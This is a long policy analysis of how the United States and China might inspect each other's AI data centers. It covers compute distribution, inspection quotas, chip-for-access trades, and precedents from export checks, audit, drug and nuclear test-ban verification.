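Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China. Chinese companies owned a smaller share, just over 5% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, but that figure leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by then, roughly a third of the country's compute.

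American sites are also much bigger. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 99 sites, most of them in the United States. The table compares the two with the most compute to two Chinese sites, using figures from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* and *Alibaba Zhangbei*. An H100 equivalent is the amount of any chip that matches one H100's peak speed.

| Site | Compute (H100 equivalents) | Power for computing equipment | Compute per megawatt |
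|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW | 1,200 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 1,019,000 | 824 MW | 1,200 |
| Huawei Horinger, Inner Mongolia | 81,000 | 170 MW | 480 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei, Hebei | 32,000 | 169 MW | 190 |

China seems to spread its chips over many smaller sites. Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) cites a Chinese government-affiliated institute that counted more than 250 AI data centers, built or announced, by mid-2024.

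If inspectors could go everywhere, the United States would have to show them about seven times as much hardware as China would. But inspectors learn little from seeing more copies of the same chip, and much of what a Chinese inspector could count at Colossus 2 is already on the internet.

### What outsiders already know

Analysts in China can read published information about American AI data centers without entering the United States. Developers normally need an air-quality permit for a data center's backup diesel generators. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, local governments often post the permit applications online, sometimes with blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name. For Stargate Abilene, Epoch AI found six sources on power capacity, with estimates ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and settled on 147.

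The public record on China is thinner. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese compute as lower bounds and leaves China out of its chart of planned clusters because it has too little information. Some activity at Chinese sites is still visible. At Horinger, Epoch AI's analysts used satellite images to work out which buildings were running, based on blurred cooling fans and parked cars, and a local government announced when another building had completed its acceptance filing. The analysts still had to estimate the number of chips inside. Epoch AI notes that evidence about smuggled chips comes mainly from public indictments and journalism.

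Washington would therefore learn more from a chip count than Beijing would, and China would give up more secrecy. Daley points out that outage records could also show how reliable a country's computing base is. China probably has more reason to hide that, because it uses a mixture of Huawei, smuggled and export-grade chips.

The balance between the two sides starts to shift when inspectors can read usage logs. A Chinese inspector would learn who uses an American data center and how much of it they use. Permits don't include this information, and Epoch AI often can't determine it because the rental deals between AI developers and cloud companies are often secret.

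### Models and methods

According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. An analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, adds about two months to the gap because American developers hold back their strongest models for longer than Chinese developers do. The newsletter Gradient Flow is less certain about who leads overall. In its view, the lead has changed hands more than once since early 2025, but the Americans have a large advantage in coding agents.

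ChinaTalk also estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow American ones so closely. They train on the outputs of American models, adopt techniques that others have already tested, and buy the same training data later for less. A Chinese inspector who read an American developer's code would learn some of its techniques sooner. An American inspector reading Chinese code would find mostly familiar methods, though Chinese developers, who are short of chips, have found some good ways to save compute.

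Theft of model weights would also hurt the United States more than China. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, so a thief gains nothing by stealing them after release, while the leading American models are closed. But published weights don't reveal the training data or methods, and developers in both countries keep unreleased models secret.

The two sides may also differ in who would use the findings. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes a more active state in China, with an $8.2 billion fund for AI start-ups, state-backed laboratories and a national network to pool computing from public and private data centers. A Chinese inspector who learned an American company's methods would report to a government that funds that company's competitors. In 2015 Presidents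 Barack Obama and Xi promised not to support cyber theft of trade secrets for commercial gain, but American companies would be unwise to rely on that promise. The pooled network could also be a problem for China, because one operator's records might reveal the workings of many other sites.

Equal inspection rights would still favor one side, because a chip count would harm China more and a code review would harm the United States more.

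### Rented chips abroad

Chinese developers do much of their most advanced work outside China. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, rented clusters abroad make up about a fifth of China's compute but a third of what it can use to train leading models, the equivalent of roughly 1.2 million H100s. Three sites in Johor, Malaysia, hold about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants.

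An agreement that covered only American and Chinese territory would miss all of this. China would have less to show inspectors, and a Chinese developer could move a forbidden training run to Malaysia. But the United States has other ways to monitor data centers abroad. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a license to supply chips to any foreign data center that gives Chinese companies more compute than about 760 H100s provide, and a data center that won't answer questions about its customers is treated as a possible violator. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that some existing operators must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. Tom's Hardware reports in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that Nvidia now requires tracking for Southeast Asian companies that want to become its cloud partners.

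China has no comparable power over the foreign data centers that American companies use. The American advantage depends on enforcement, which ChinaTalk doubts, partly because Trump successfully pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang a week after the rule came out. The two governments would also need Malaysia's consent to include the rented chips in an inspection agreement.

### Five visits each

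An equal quota of visits can treat two states unequally, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose State A has 40 declared sites, five with 450,000 chips each and 35 with 50,000 each. State B has ten sites with 40,000 chips each. Each state may make five visits a year to the other.

Five visits a year cover 12.5% of A's sites and 50% of B's. If B breaks the agreement at one site and A's inspectors choose sites at random, they have a 50% chance of visiting that site within a year. If A does the same, B's inspectors have only a 12.5% chance. If the violation continues and the inspectors choose again at random each year, the chances over four years rise to 94% for A's inspectors and 41% for B's.

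| Rule | Visits A accepts | Visits B accepts | Share of A's sites | Share of B's sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five visits each | 5 | 5 | 12.5% | 50% |
| Half of each state's sites | 20 | 5 | 50% | 50% |
| One visit per 100,000 chips | 40 | 4 | 100% | 40% |
| One visit to each site above 100,000 chips | 5 | 0 | 12.5% | 0% |

A would call the first rule fair because each state admits the same number of foreign teams, and could add that inspectors see 100,000 chips on an average visit to A but only 40,000 on an average visit to B. B would prefer the second rule, which gives each side the same chance of catching a violation, but A would then have to accept 20 visits. Both positions have merit, since the first rule equalizes the burden of inspection and the second equalizes the assurance it provides. B could also make coverage nearly equal by accepting only one visit itself, but A would then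 have only a 10% chance of catching a violation in a year.

State A is the United States and State B is China if the agreement covers only very large sites. If it also covers small ones, China's 250 or more data centers might make it State A, in which case Beijing would prefer five visits each. Nobody outside China can be sure, because Epoch AI's database covers only about 46% of the world's AI compute and misses many smaller sites.

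Equal quotas worked better in the Cold War, when the two sides had similar arsenals and each could monitor one of the other's missile factories.

### Can a different rule fix it?

Quotas based on compute, which sound fairer than quotas based on sites, would require inspectors to know each country's total compute first. For China, that total is one of the main things an inspection would reveal. American officials would also worry that the other country's missing chips were the ones that mattered.

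Negotiators could instead limit visits to the largest sites, but they would have to choose whether to measure size by power or by compute. A threshold of 100 megawatts would cover both Horinger and Zhangbei. A threshold of 100,000 H100 equivalents would currently cover neither, because Chinese sites get less compute from each megawatt. Washington would therefore have reason to prefer a power threshold, and Beijing a compute threshold, though Horinger should reach the compute threshold around 22 December if a fourth building opens when Epoch AI expects. Either threshold would need regular revision, since the record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

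Another option is to open each country's five largest sites, whatever their size. The five American sites with the most compute hold about 4.9 million H100 equivalents in total. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *Not All Compute is Created Equal* put China's entire stock at 2.5 to 2.8 million. The United States would be showing far more hardware, but if the inspectors only counted chips, they would see little more than Epoch AI already publishes. This seems the most promising site rule for Washington, and for the same reason Beijing would want something in return.

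Both governments would want to exempt military sites. If each could exempt 5% of its compute, then by Epoch AI's figures the American exemption would cover 3.6% of the world's total, which is more than a third of all the compute in China, and the Chinese exemption would cover 0.5%. Exempting an equal number of chips would instead favor China. An allowance of 100,000 H100 equivalents would be trivial for the United States but could hide the whole of Horinger. The exemption would also need a definition of "military". China's policy of combining military and civilian development, which Strider and SCSP describe, would make it hard for an outsider to dispute the label.

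### Access in exchange for chips

If no rule on visits can equalize the losses, one side could compensate the other. The obvious thing to offer is chips, which the United States controls and China wants. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a similar global arrangement, a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which only countries that comply with an international agency's safeguards could import the most advanced chips.

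States have accepted unequal arms control deals before. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, cite the 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. They argue that a disadvantaged state may accept such a deal because the alternative is worse, and give the Treaty of Versailles, which disarmed Germany after the First World War, as an extreme example. Neither precedent is very encouraging, since Germany evaded the limits and then openly renounced them in 1935, and the United States left the Iran deal in 2018 while international inspectors were still finding Iran in compliance.

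Allowing chip exports in return for inspection would at least give China a reason to accept a count that disadvantages it more than the United States. Legal sales would weaken the market for smuggled chips, and inspectors would know the serial numbers of the chips sold legally. The United States could deliver these chips in installments, each after a successful round of visits.

The strongest objection is that the chips would help China catch up. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Anthropic wants tighter export controls for much the same reason. The exchange would also be hard to reverse, since China could expel the inspectors after the last delivery and the United States could restore its controls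 after counting China's chips.

China would have particular reason to fear the second outcome. In December 2025, John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, proposed capping China's total AI compute at 10% of the American level. Based on Epoch AI's figures for each country's share, China is already at about 14%, so supporters of the cap could use an inspection that confirmed this to argue for cutting China's supply.

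Rented compute might be a better thing to offer in exchange for inspections than exported chips. The chips would stay in a third country, and the United States could end the arrangement by withdrawing a license. The Commerce Department decides these licenses case by case and has not stated its criteria, so it could make acceptance of inspections one of them. This would suit the United States better than China, which would give up information it could not take back in return for access that the United States could suddenly end.

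### The nuclear bargain

Most countries already accept an unequal inspection system. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, more than 180 states without nuclear weapons have put all their civilian nuclear material under IAEA inspection. The five recognized weapon states (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) admit inspectors only under voluntary offers.

During negotiations over the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, West Germany, Japan and others feared that inspectors would burden their nuclear industries and expose commercial secrets while American competitors escaped inspection. President Lyndon Johnson responded in December 1967 by promising to open American nuclear facilities as well, with an exception for national security. The resulting agreement, which took effect in 1980, makes nearly 300 sites eligible for inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency has inspected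 only a handful at a time because it prefers to spend its money in countries that might build their first nuclear weapon.

China's list of civilian sites is narrower in form than the American offer, which covers everything Washington does not exclude. In practice, inspectors cannot check the size of an arsenal under either offer. The offers let the weapon states share some of the inconvenience of inspection, and they give the IAEA experience at advanced plants.

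Two governments could fairly easily copy this arrangement for AI, each choosing which data centers to open. The visits might be useful practice, but they would be nearly worthless as a check on a rival, because each side would most want to see the sites the other had left off its list.

The treaty's deeper inequality would be harder to copy. It separates the five weapon states from everyone else, and the United States and China are both in the privileged group. An AI agreement between them that copied this division would require one to accept a lower status than the other. The states that accept full nuclear inspection also got help with civilian nuclear power and other benefits in return. For many, these included the protection of an alliance with the United States, which it is not going to offer China. Most of these states had no plans to build a bomb, whereas China is already building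 advanced AI and does not intend to stop. Among the states that did want a bomb, India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

The nuclear model fits third countries better. Washington and Moscow were rivals when they negotiated the treaty, but both wanted to keep other states from getting the bomb. The United States and China could likewise agree that any other country with a large stock of AI chips must admit inspectors. Such a rule would still affect the two unequally at first, because some of the most important sites would be in Johor, where the tenants are mostly Chinese.

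## Where do regulators already inspect sites in another country?

American officials already supervise some data centers in Malaysia and the Gulf, because they use chips from American companies. American officials also visit Chinese importers and read Chinese audit files, and Chinese drug inspectors have visited factories in the United States. In each case, the inspected business wants something the inspecting state controls.

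| Case | Who checks whom | What the inspected side gains | Protection for secrets | If it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers with American chips | US officials and chip sellers check operators abroad | American chips | Terms mostly unpublished | No more chips |
| End-use checks | US officials visit Chinese buyers | American goods | Chinese officials attend | The buyer goes on a restricted list |
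| Audits | US inspectors review Chinese audit firms | A US stock listing for the firms' clients | Hong Kong location, some data view-only | The clients lose their US listings |
| Drug factories | Each country visits the other's plants | Drug sales | Laws against disclosing trade secrets | Import ban |
| EU AI Act | EU officials check foreign developers' models, without visits abroad | Sales in the EU | Confidentiality rules | Fines or removal from the market |

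### American chips in foreign data centers

In October 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, came closest to a regular inspection system for AI data centers. Under its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), a foreign data center could become a "validated end user" and receive chips without a separate license for each shipment. China was not eligible. An applicant had to agree to on-site reviews by American officials, who would look for smuggled chips and misused computing power. It also had to describe its network and security plans, list its current and potential customers, and report twice a year. Its government had to assure the American government about how the chips would be used.

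This is much of the collateral information that makes governments nervous about inspection, and operators were expected to volunteer it to get the chips. But few visits, if any, can have followed, because BIS planned to name each approved data center in its regulations and seems never to have named one. The November 2026 rule on remote access abolished the program, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

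The Gulf deals are further along, but less is known about their terms. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates agreed on a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which could power up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips, according to an estimate quoted by ChinaTalk. The agreement's safeguards were not public at the time. The administration later promised "rigorous security and reporting requirements" for Gulf licenses, as quoted in Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), but did not say how often Americans would visit.

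In July 2026 Washington loosened the controls further. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) gives Emirati government agencies and a list of approved companies access to advanced chips without a license. BIS keeps an export control officer in the country and works with local authorities against smuggling. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* explains that two Emirati companies, G42 and Core42, have approval for 270 days. By 6 April 2027 they must become American companies or apply again. That condition substitutes for inspection, since American officials have far more power over a company under American law than over a foreign company they visit occasionally. The condition would not work with China, which is not going to let its developers become American.

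The November rule relies mainly on paperwork. According to BIS (2026), which issued the rule, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it to stop Chinese companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the chip controls. The chip's seller must find out who the data center's customers are and whether they have Chinese owners. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule also covers a non-Chinese customer that trains models for a Chinese company. Operators can't avoid it by splitting the work among connected sites. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a change of customer can trigger the license requirement even for chips installed before the rule was issued.

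BIS wants customer records because neither a satellite nor an electricity meter would reveal that a Chinese customer had crossed its new threshold. The limit is 12 million in "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 989 × 16, or 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s, which draw about half a megawatt. Morgan Lewis describes earlier guidance in which BIS told sellers to look harder at data centers above 10 megawatts. A customer could cross the new threshold with about a twentieth of that power.

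It is too early to know how well the rule works, because operators with existing Chinese customers are still within the 90-day grace period that Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes. The rule may also face a legal challenge. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was a service outside its rules, and Congress has not passed a bill BIS supported that would extend its authority. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore expresses doubt that BIS has the authority for the whole rule.

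Malaysia's response may be more useful to negotiators than the rule itself. Its deputy trade minister, Sim Tze Tzin, told parliament that Malaysia would investigate suspected re-exports itself, under its own law, but that operators who want advanced American chips must follow American rules (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*). Malaysia will also require data centers to disclose their chip imports and power use (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). The host state therefore collects the information without letting foreign officials into the data centers. Malaysia has good reason to cooperate because Commerce has said it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion.

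Beijing called the rule "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*, and CNA reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. China objects to American officials policing Chinese customers in a third country, and that objection would apply more strongly to inspections of a data center in China.

### American checks on Chinese buyers

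American export officials inspect businesses in China. They make these visits, called end-use checks, either before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) grants a license, to see whether the company is a genuine buyer, or after delivery, to see whether the goods are where they should be. The two countries' commerce ministries agreed on the procedure in an exchange of letters in 2004. BIS requests a visit, and China's Ministry of Commerce arranges it and sends its own officials along. In return, Chinese companies could buy American technology that Washington might otherwise have withheld.

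The Chinese escorts protect the company's secrets and let Beijing say that no foreign agency is enforcing its own law alone on Chinese soil. The company also gets advance notice, because the ministry has to arrange the date. Notice matters little when inspectors are checking whether a large machine tool is still bolted to the factory floor, but it would matter much more at a data center, where an operator could use the time to end a training run and delete the logs.

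For years the arrangement's main weakness was delay. If the ministry did not schedule a visit, BIS could put the buyer on its Unverified List, which makes purchases slower and more closely documented, but it had no deadline for doing so. BIS set deadlines on 7 October 2022. If a government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS starts moving the company to the Unverified List. After another 60 days, it starts moving the company to the Entity List, which makes most licenses hard to get. BIS added 31 Chinese organizations to the Unverified List on the day it set these deadlines.

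By mid-December the Chinese ministry had arranged enough visits for BIS to take 25 Chinese companies off the list. The threat to the companies explains the change better than the pandemic does. The ministry had blamed the pandemic for some earlier delays, but most of these visits must have taken place while China's strict pandemic controls were still in force. BIS kept removing companies, and its *Removals From the Unverified List* (2024) includes a company in Xiamen that officials had been able to verify.

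The new policy works because it punishes the company for its government's refusal. The company then has a reason to lobby that government, and the United States doesn't need to threaten China as a whole. But the company may have done nothing wrong, and the arrangement gives China no right to inspect anyone in the United States.

An older validated end-user program, which began in 2007, covered China and let approved factories there import American equipment in return for reporting and on-site reviews. BIS's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) ended this approval for plants belonging to Intel, Samsung and SK hynix at the end of 2025. The US government presented the change as closing a loophole and did not accuse the plants of failing a review. A Chinese data center operator considering a similar offer would notice that following the rules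 had not protected the plants from losing their approval.

For newer chip sales to China, Washington has tried to do more of the checking before delivery. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires an independent laboratory to test the chips before export, and it requires a list of the buyer's remote users. The laboratory can confirm a chip's performance without anyone visiting China, but it can't check how the chip is used after it arrives.

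### The audit dispute

The best evidence that pressure can open Chinese records comes from accounting. After the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the firms, including foreign ones, that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. Its inspectors choose some of a firm's audits and read the working papers, the detailed records behind the auditor's opinion, to see whether the auditor did enough to justify that opinion.

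For more than a decade, China refused to let the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, inspect accounting firms there. It said that auditors' working papers could contain state secrets and that foreign inspections infringed its sovereignty. Under rules from 2009, the papers had to stay in mainland China, and Chinese regulators had to lead any on-site inspection. A 2013 agreement let the PCAOB request documents for particular investigations, but did not allow regular inspections. The United States imposed no real penalty for the refusal during this time, and Chinese companies kept raising money in New York.

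In April 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on Nasdaq, disclosed that employees had invented about $300 million of sales. The Senate unanimously passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act the following month, and Trump signed it in December. Under the act, a company's shares would have to stop trading in the United States if the PCAOB could not inspect its auditor for three years in a row. Congress later cut the period to two years.

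In December 2021 the PCAOB formally found that it could not inspect audit firms in mainland China or Hong Kong. This put more than 200 companies at risk, with a combined value of about $1.3 trillion in early 2022. China then proposed dropping the rule that its own regulators must lead inspections, and on 26 August 2022 the two sides signed an agreement. It contained three things the PCAOB had insisted on:

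- The PCAOB alone chooses which firms and audits to inspect, without consulting the Chinese authorities.
- Its inspectors see complete working papers, with nothing blacked out, and can keep the information they need.
- They can interview and take testimony from the auditors' staff.

China got some protection in return. Its regulators pass on the documents and take part in the interviews. Inspectors may read certain sensitive information, such as personal data, but not take it away. The first inspections took place in Hong Kong rather than on the mainland, and the Chinese authorities could examine the papers before the American inspectors saw them.

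Two weeks before China agreed to full access, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and Sinopec, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. They gave commercial reasons, but they were among the companies whose papers Beijing would most have wanted to protect. If protecting those papers was part of the reason they left, China agreed to full access only after some of its most sensitive companies had moved out of inspectors' reach.

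More than 30 PCAOB staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong that autumn. They inspected KPMG's mainland Chinese firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm, and reviewed four audits at each. They found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits (all four of KPMG's and three of PwC's), meaning that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. The share for all the firms the PCAOB inspected that year was about 40%. The PCAOB called the results unacceptable but said that first inspections in other countries had produced similar ones. Eight audits are far too few to judge a whole profession, and a weak audit does not prove that the company's accounts are false.

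The PCAOB announced in December 2022 that it had received complete access, which removed the immediate threat of delisting. In 2023 it fined PwC's mainland and Hong Kong firms a total of $7 million because staff had shared answers to internal training tests. The PCAOB does not appear to have withdrawn its 2022 finding, so the agreement seems to have survived into 2026 despite disputes over tariffs and chips. If China obstructed the inspectors again, the PCAOB could find that it no longer had full access, and the two-year period before delisting would start again.

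Audit inspections are a more encouraging precedent than China's voluntary list of nuclear sites, because the inspectors choose what to see. China agreed to that only when a law set a penalty and a deadline. But an auditor's working papers describe a company's past finances, and China could decide that a leak would do limited damage. The same rule would be harder to accept for a data center, where an inspector might pick a file containing the training methods for an unreleased model.

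### Drug factories

Medicine is unusual because American and Chinese regulators inspect each other's industries. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) visits Chinese factories that make drugs or ingredients for the American market. It opened an office in Beijing in November 2008, after contaminated heparin, a blood thinner made with Chinese ingredients, was linked to dozens of deaths. The FDA had never inspected the Chinese plant involved, because it had confused the plant with another with a similar name.

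China's National Medical Products Administration inspects foreign factories that sell to China. In March 2020 it suspended imports of the cancer drug Abraxane after inspecting an American plant that made it. The United States did not treat this as an attack on its sovereignty, and the manufacturer had a commercial reason to fix the problems.

If a foreign factory delays, limits or refuses an inspection, a 2012 American law treats its drugs as adulterated, and the FDA can stop them at the border. American law also makes it a crime for FDA staff to reveal trade secrets. A drug manufacturer can accept that protection more easily than an AI developer would, because the manufacturer has already described its process to the regulator in order to sell the drug, and a patent may protect the drug even if someone learns how to make it.

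The host government can still obstruct inspections. From 2012 China held up visas for additional FDA inspectors, and the dispute eased only after Vice President Biden raised it in Beijing in December 2013. In 2024 some German drug inspectors were reportedly unwilling to travel to China because they feared arrest under its espionage law. The FDA has usually given foreign factories weeks of notice, while its visits to American ones are mostly unannounced. In May 2025 it said it would make more unannounced visits abroad.

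Reciprocity works for medicine inspections because both countries import medicine and patients in both are safer when factories are clean. Finding a contaminated production line does not weaken the inspected country's position against a rival, but finding that its leading AI developer is short of chips might.

### Europe's powers over foreign AI developers

The European Union's AI Act applies to any developer that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its developer must test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. A developer outside the EU normally has to appoint a representative inside it.

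The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. It can ask for access to a model through its ordinary interface or, if necessary, to its source code. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order the developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential.

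None of these powers lets Commission officials enter a data center in Texas or Inner Mongolia. The Act's rules for general-purpose models do not provide for on-site inspections, although national authorities can inspect sites in their own countries when supervising some AI products. The Commission would examine the model from Brussels and penalize a developer that gave it false information. This is enough to test how a released model behaves, but it would not show whether the developer was training a second model it had not mentioned.

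The US government has responded with threats, mostly over Europe's digital rules in general. In August 2025, Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules or taxes he considered unfair to American companies. That December, the US trade representative named European companies that the US could restrict in return, including SAP, Spotify and the AI developer Mistral. The EU can use its market to get information from American developers, but it also needs American chips for its data centers. Most of the leading American developers have nevertheless signed the EU's voluntary code on how to comply with the Act. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the part on safety and security.

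### Could market access open AI data centers?

The United States already has some influence in third countries. Malaysia and the Emirates put up with American conditions because they want American chips and have few good alternatives. The United States could probably get regular visits to data centers in Johor by restoring something like the program it abolished in November.

China also depends on American chips. In October the Institute for Progress estimated that rented data centers abroad would supply about 24% of China's compute by the end of 2026 and 31% a year later, with about three-quarters of it in Southeast Asia, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*. These forecasts, made before the new rule, suggest that the United States can threaten a substantial part of China's compute.

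But the threat of delisting worked because Chinese companies could keep their listings if they let the inspectors in. American chip policy is meant to limit China's compute, however open China is about how it is used. Under the present rules, an operator in Inner Mongolia that let in American inspectors would get no better chips. Trump told Fox News that Nvidia's Blackwell chips might go to China in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced, but CNA's account of the interview mentions no inspections in exchange. To trade chips for inspections, Washington would have to offer some that it now withholds, and do so before Huawei can replace them.

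China has little comparable influence over American data centers. Its drug regulator could inspect an American plant because the manufacturer wanted to sell in China, but OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models there, so China cannot threaten to ban them. It does control most of the world's processing of rare earths, metals that the electronics and weapons industries need. In October 2025, it responded to an extension of American export restrictions with sweeping controls on rare earths, and both governments then shelved their measures, according to CNA. The threat was effective, but it affected whole industries, and China would probably save it for something it wants more than a data center inspection.

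A company will accept inspectors when it expects to gain more from access to the market than it could lose through a leak. Chinese companies listed in New York had much to gain and risked the contents of some audit files. A leading AI developer would risk model weights and methods that may be worth more than its sales in any one foreign country. If inspectors only counted chips, the risk would be much smaller, and market access might be enough to persuade the owner of a commercial data center.

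The threat of losing market access would not persuade an owner who doesn't need the market. PetroChina could delist from the New York Stock Exchange because it had other ways to raise money, and a military data center running on domestic chips has no foreign sales or supplies to lose.

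## How did rival states come to accept inspectors before?

The United States and the Soviet Union began arguing about inspectors in Geneva in 1958, and 30 years later they stationed some at the gates of each other's missile factories. In between, they tried several smaller steps, and Soviet leaders came to value secrecy less. The United States could not get inspectors into Soviet missile factories by threatening the factories' sales, because they had no American customers.

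### Three inspections or seven

An underground nuclear test shakes the ground much as an earthquake does, and in the late 1950s seismologists often could not tell the two apart. The United States wanted a ban on all tests, with inspectors visiting the places where unexplained tremors began. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev often said that more than three visits a year would amount to spying, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an official history of the talks.

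The chief American negotiator, Arthur Dean (1963), explained in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* that Washington originally based its figure on inspecting one unexplained event in five. Soviet scientists counted at most 60 such events a year in their country, which meant 12 inspections. American scientists thought there might be 100, which meant 20. By late 1962, better instruments had allowed Dean to lower his demand to between eight and ten. He told the Soviet side that its offer of two or three amounted to one, because the United States would never dare to use its last inspection, and each one it used would start an argument about the next.

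In his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, President Kennedy (1963) tried to answer the fear of spying. He offered to accept any reasonable security measures on the journey, as long as the inspectors could confirm that they had reached the right place and search a limited area there. He also complained that Khrushchev had not matched the American reduction with a similar move.

By February 1963 the United States was demanding seven inspections, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*. At a White House meeting that month, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara said that with about 60 suspicious events a year, six to ten inspections would be enough to rule out a significant test. The State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, February 19* (1963) also records a dissent by CIA director John McCone, who thought the Soviet Union could spread a useful series of tests over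 several regions without being caught.

A simple calculation shows why the experts could not settle this. Suppose five of the 60 events are secret tests and the inspectors choose at random. Three inspections have a 23% chance of reaching at least one test, seven have a 47% chance, and 20 an 88% chance. In practice, inspectors would choose the most suspicious events, which would improve the odds, but they might also visit the right area and find nothing. More inspections are always better, but there is no clear point at which they become sufficient, so Kennedy had to decide how much risk he and the Senate would accept.

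Khrushchev had his own politics to manage. He believed that Dean had already offered two to four inspections in informal conversations without an interpreter, which Dean denied. After Kennedy rejected three inspections, a Soviet official told an American visitor that the leadership felt "hoodwinked", according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. Khrushchev withdrew the offer in July 1963. The treaty their governments signed that August banned tests in the air, in space and under water, where neither side needed inspectors, but did not ban underground tests.

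The American estimates were far too high. In 1959 an Air Force seismologist told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would look just like a five-kiloton explosion. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, put the true number at about zero. They found that by the late 1960s seismologists could meet the standard the United States had wanted in 1963. By then testing had moved underground, where six countries conducted more than 1,500 tests over three decades.

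Kennedy could not have known this. It was also harder to dismiss the American worry that a bomb exploded in a huge underground cavity might produce a much weaker signal. A physicist had calculated that the signal might be up to 300 times weaker, and opponents of a ban could cite that figure. Supporters could cite a government panel, which thought a factor of ten more likely.

### The steps before acceptance

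Scientists kept working on how to verify a test ban after the diplomats gave up. Sweden proposed a standing group to study how countries could detect tests together. The Group of Scientific Experts, mostly seismologists from both sides of the Cold War, met from 1976 to 1996 (EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, 2019). They designed a worldwide exchange of seismic data and tested it at full scale, and negotiators later built it into the comprehensive test ban treaty of 1996. That treaty has never entered into force, but its network of 170 seismic stations has detected North Korea's tests. The group's work made a future agreement easier to check, but it couldn't create the political will for one.

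Soviet policy began to change after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985. Egel and Vaynman note that earlier leaders had feared openness partly because it might make citizens doubt the Soviet system. In 1986 the Soviet Academy of Sciences let a private American group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, install seismometers near the main Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk, though the Americans had to switch them off during Soviet tests.

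In September 1986, 35 countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, agreed in Stockholm to give each other 42 days' notice of large military exercises in Europe. A country with doubts could send up to four inspectors. The host could not refuse and had to let them in within 36 hours, though it could keep them out of defense installations. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the Soviet general staff, came to Stockholm to announce that his government would accept inspections. No country had to accept more than three inspections a year, the same number Khrushchev had once offered. Three were enough this time because satellites could already see a large exercise, and a mistake about one would do much less harm than missing a series of nuclear tests.

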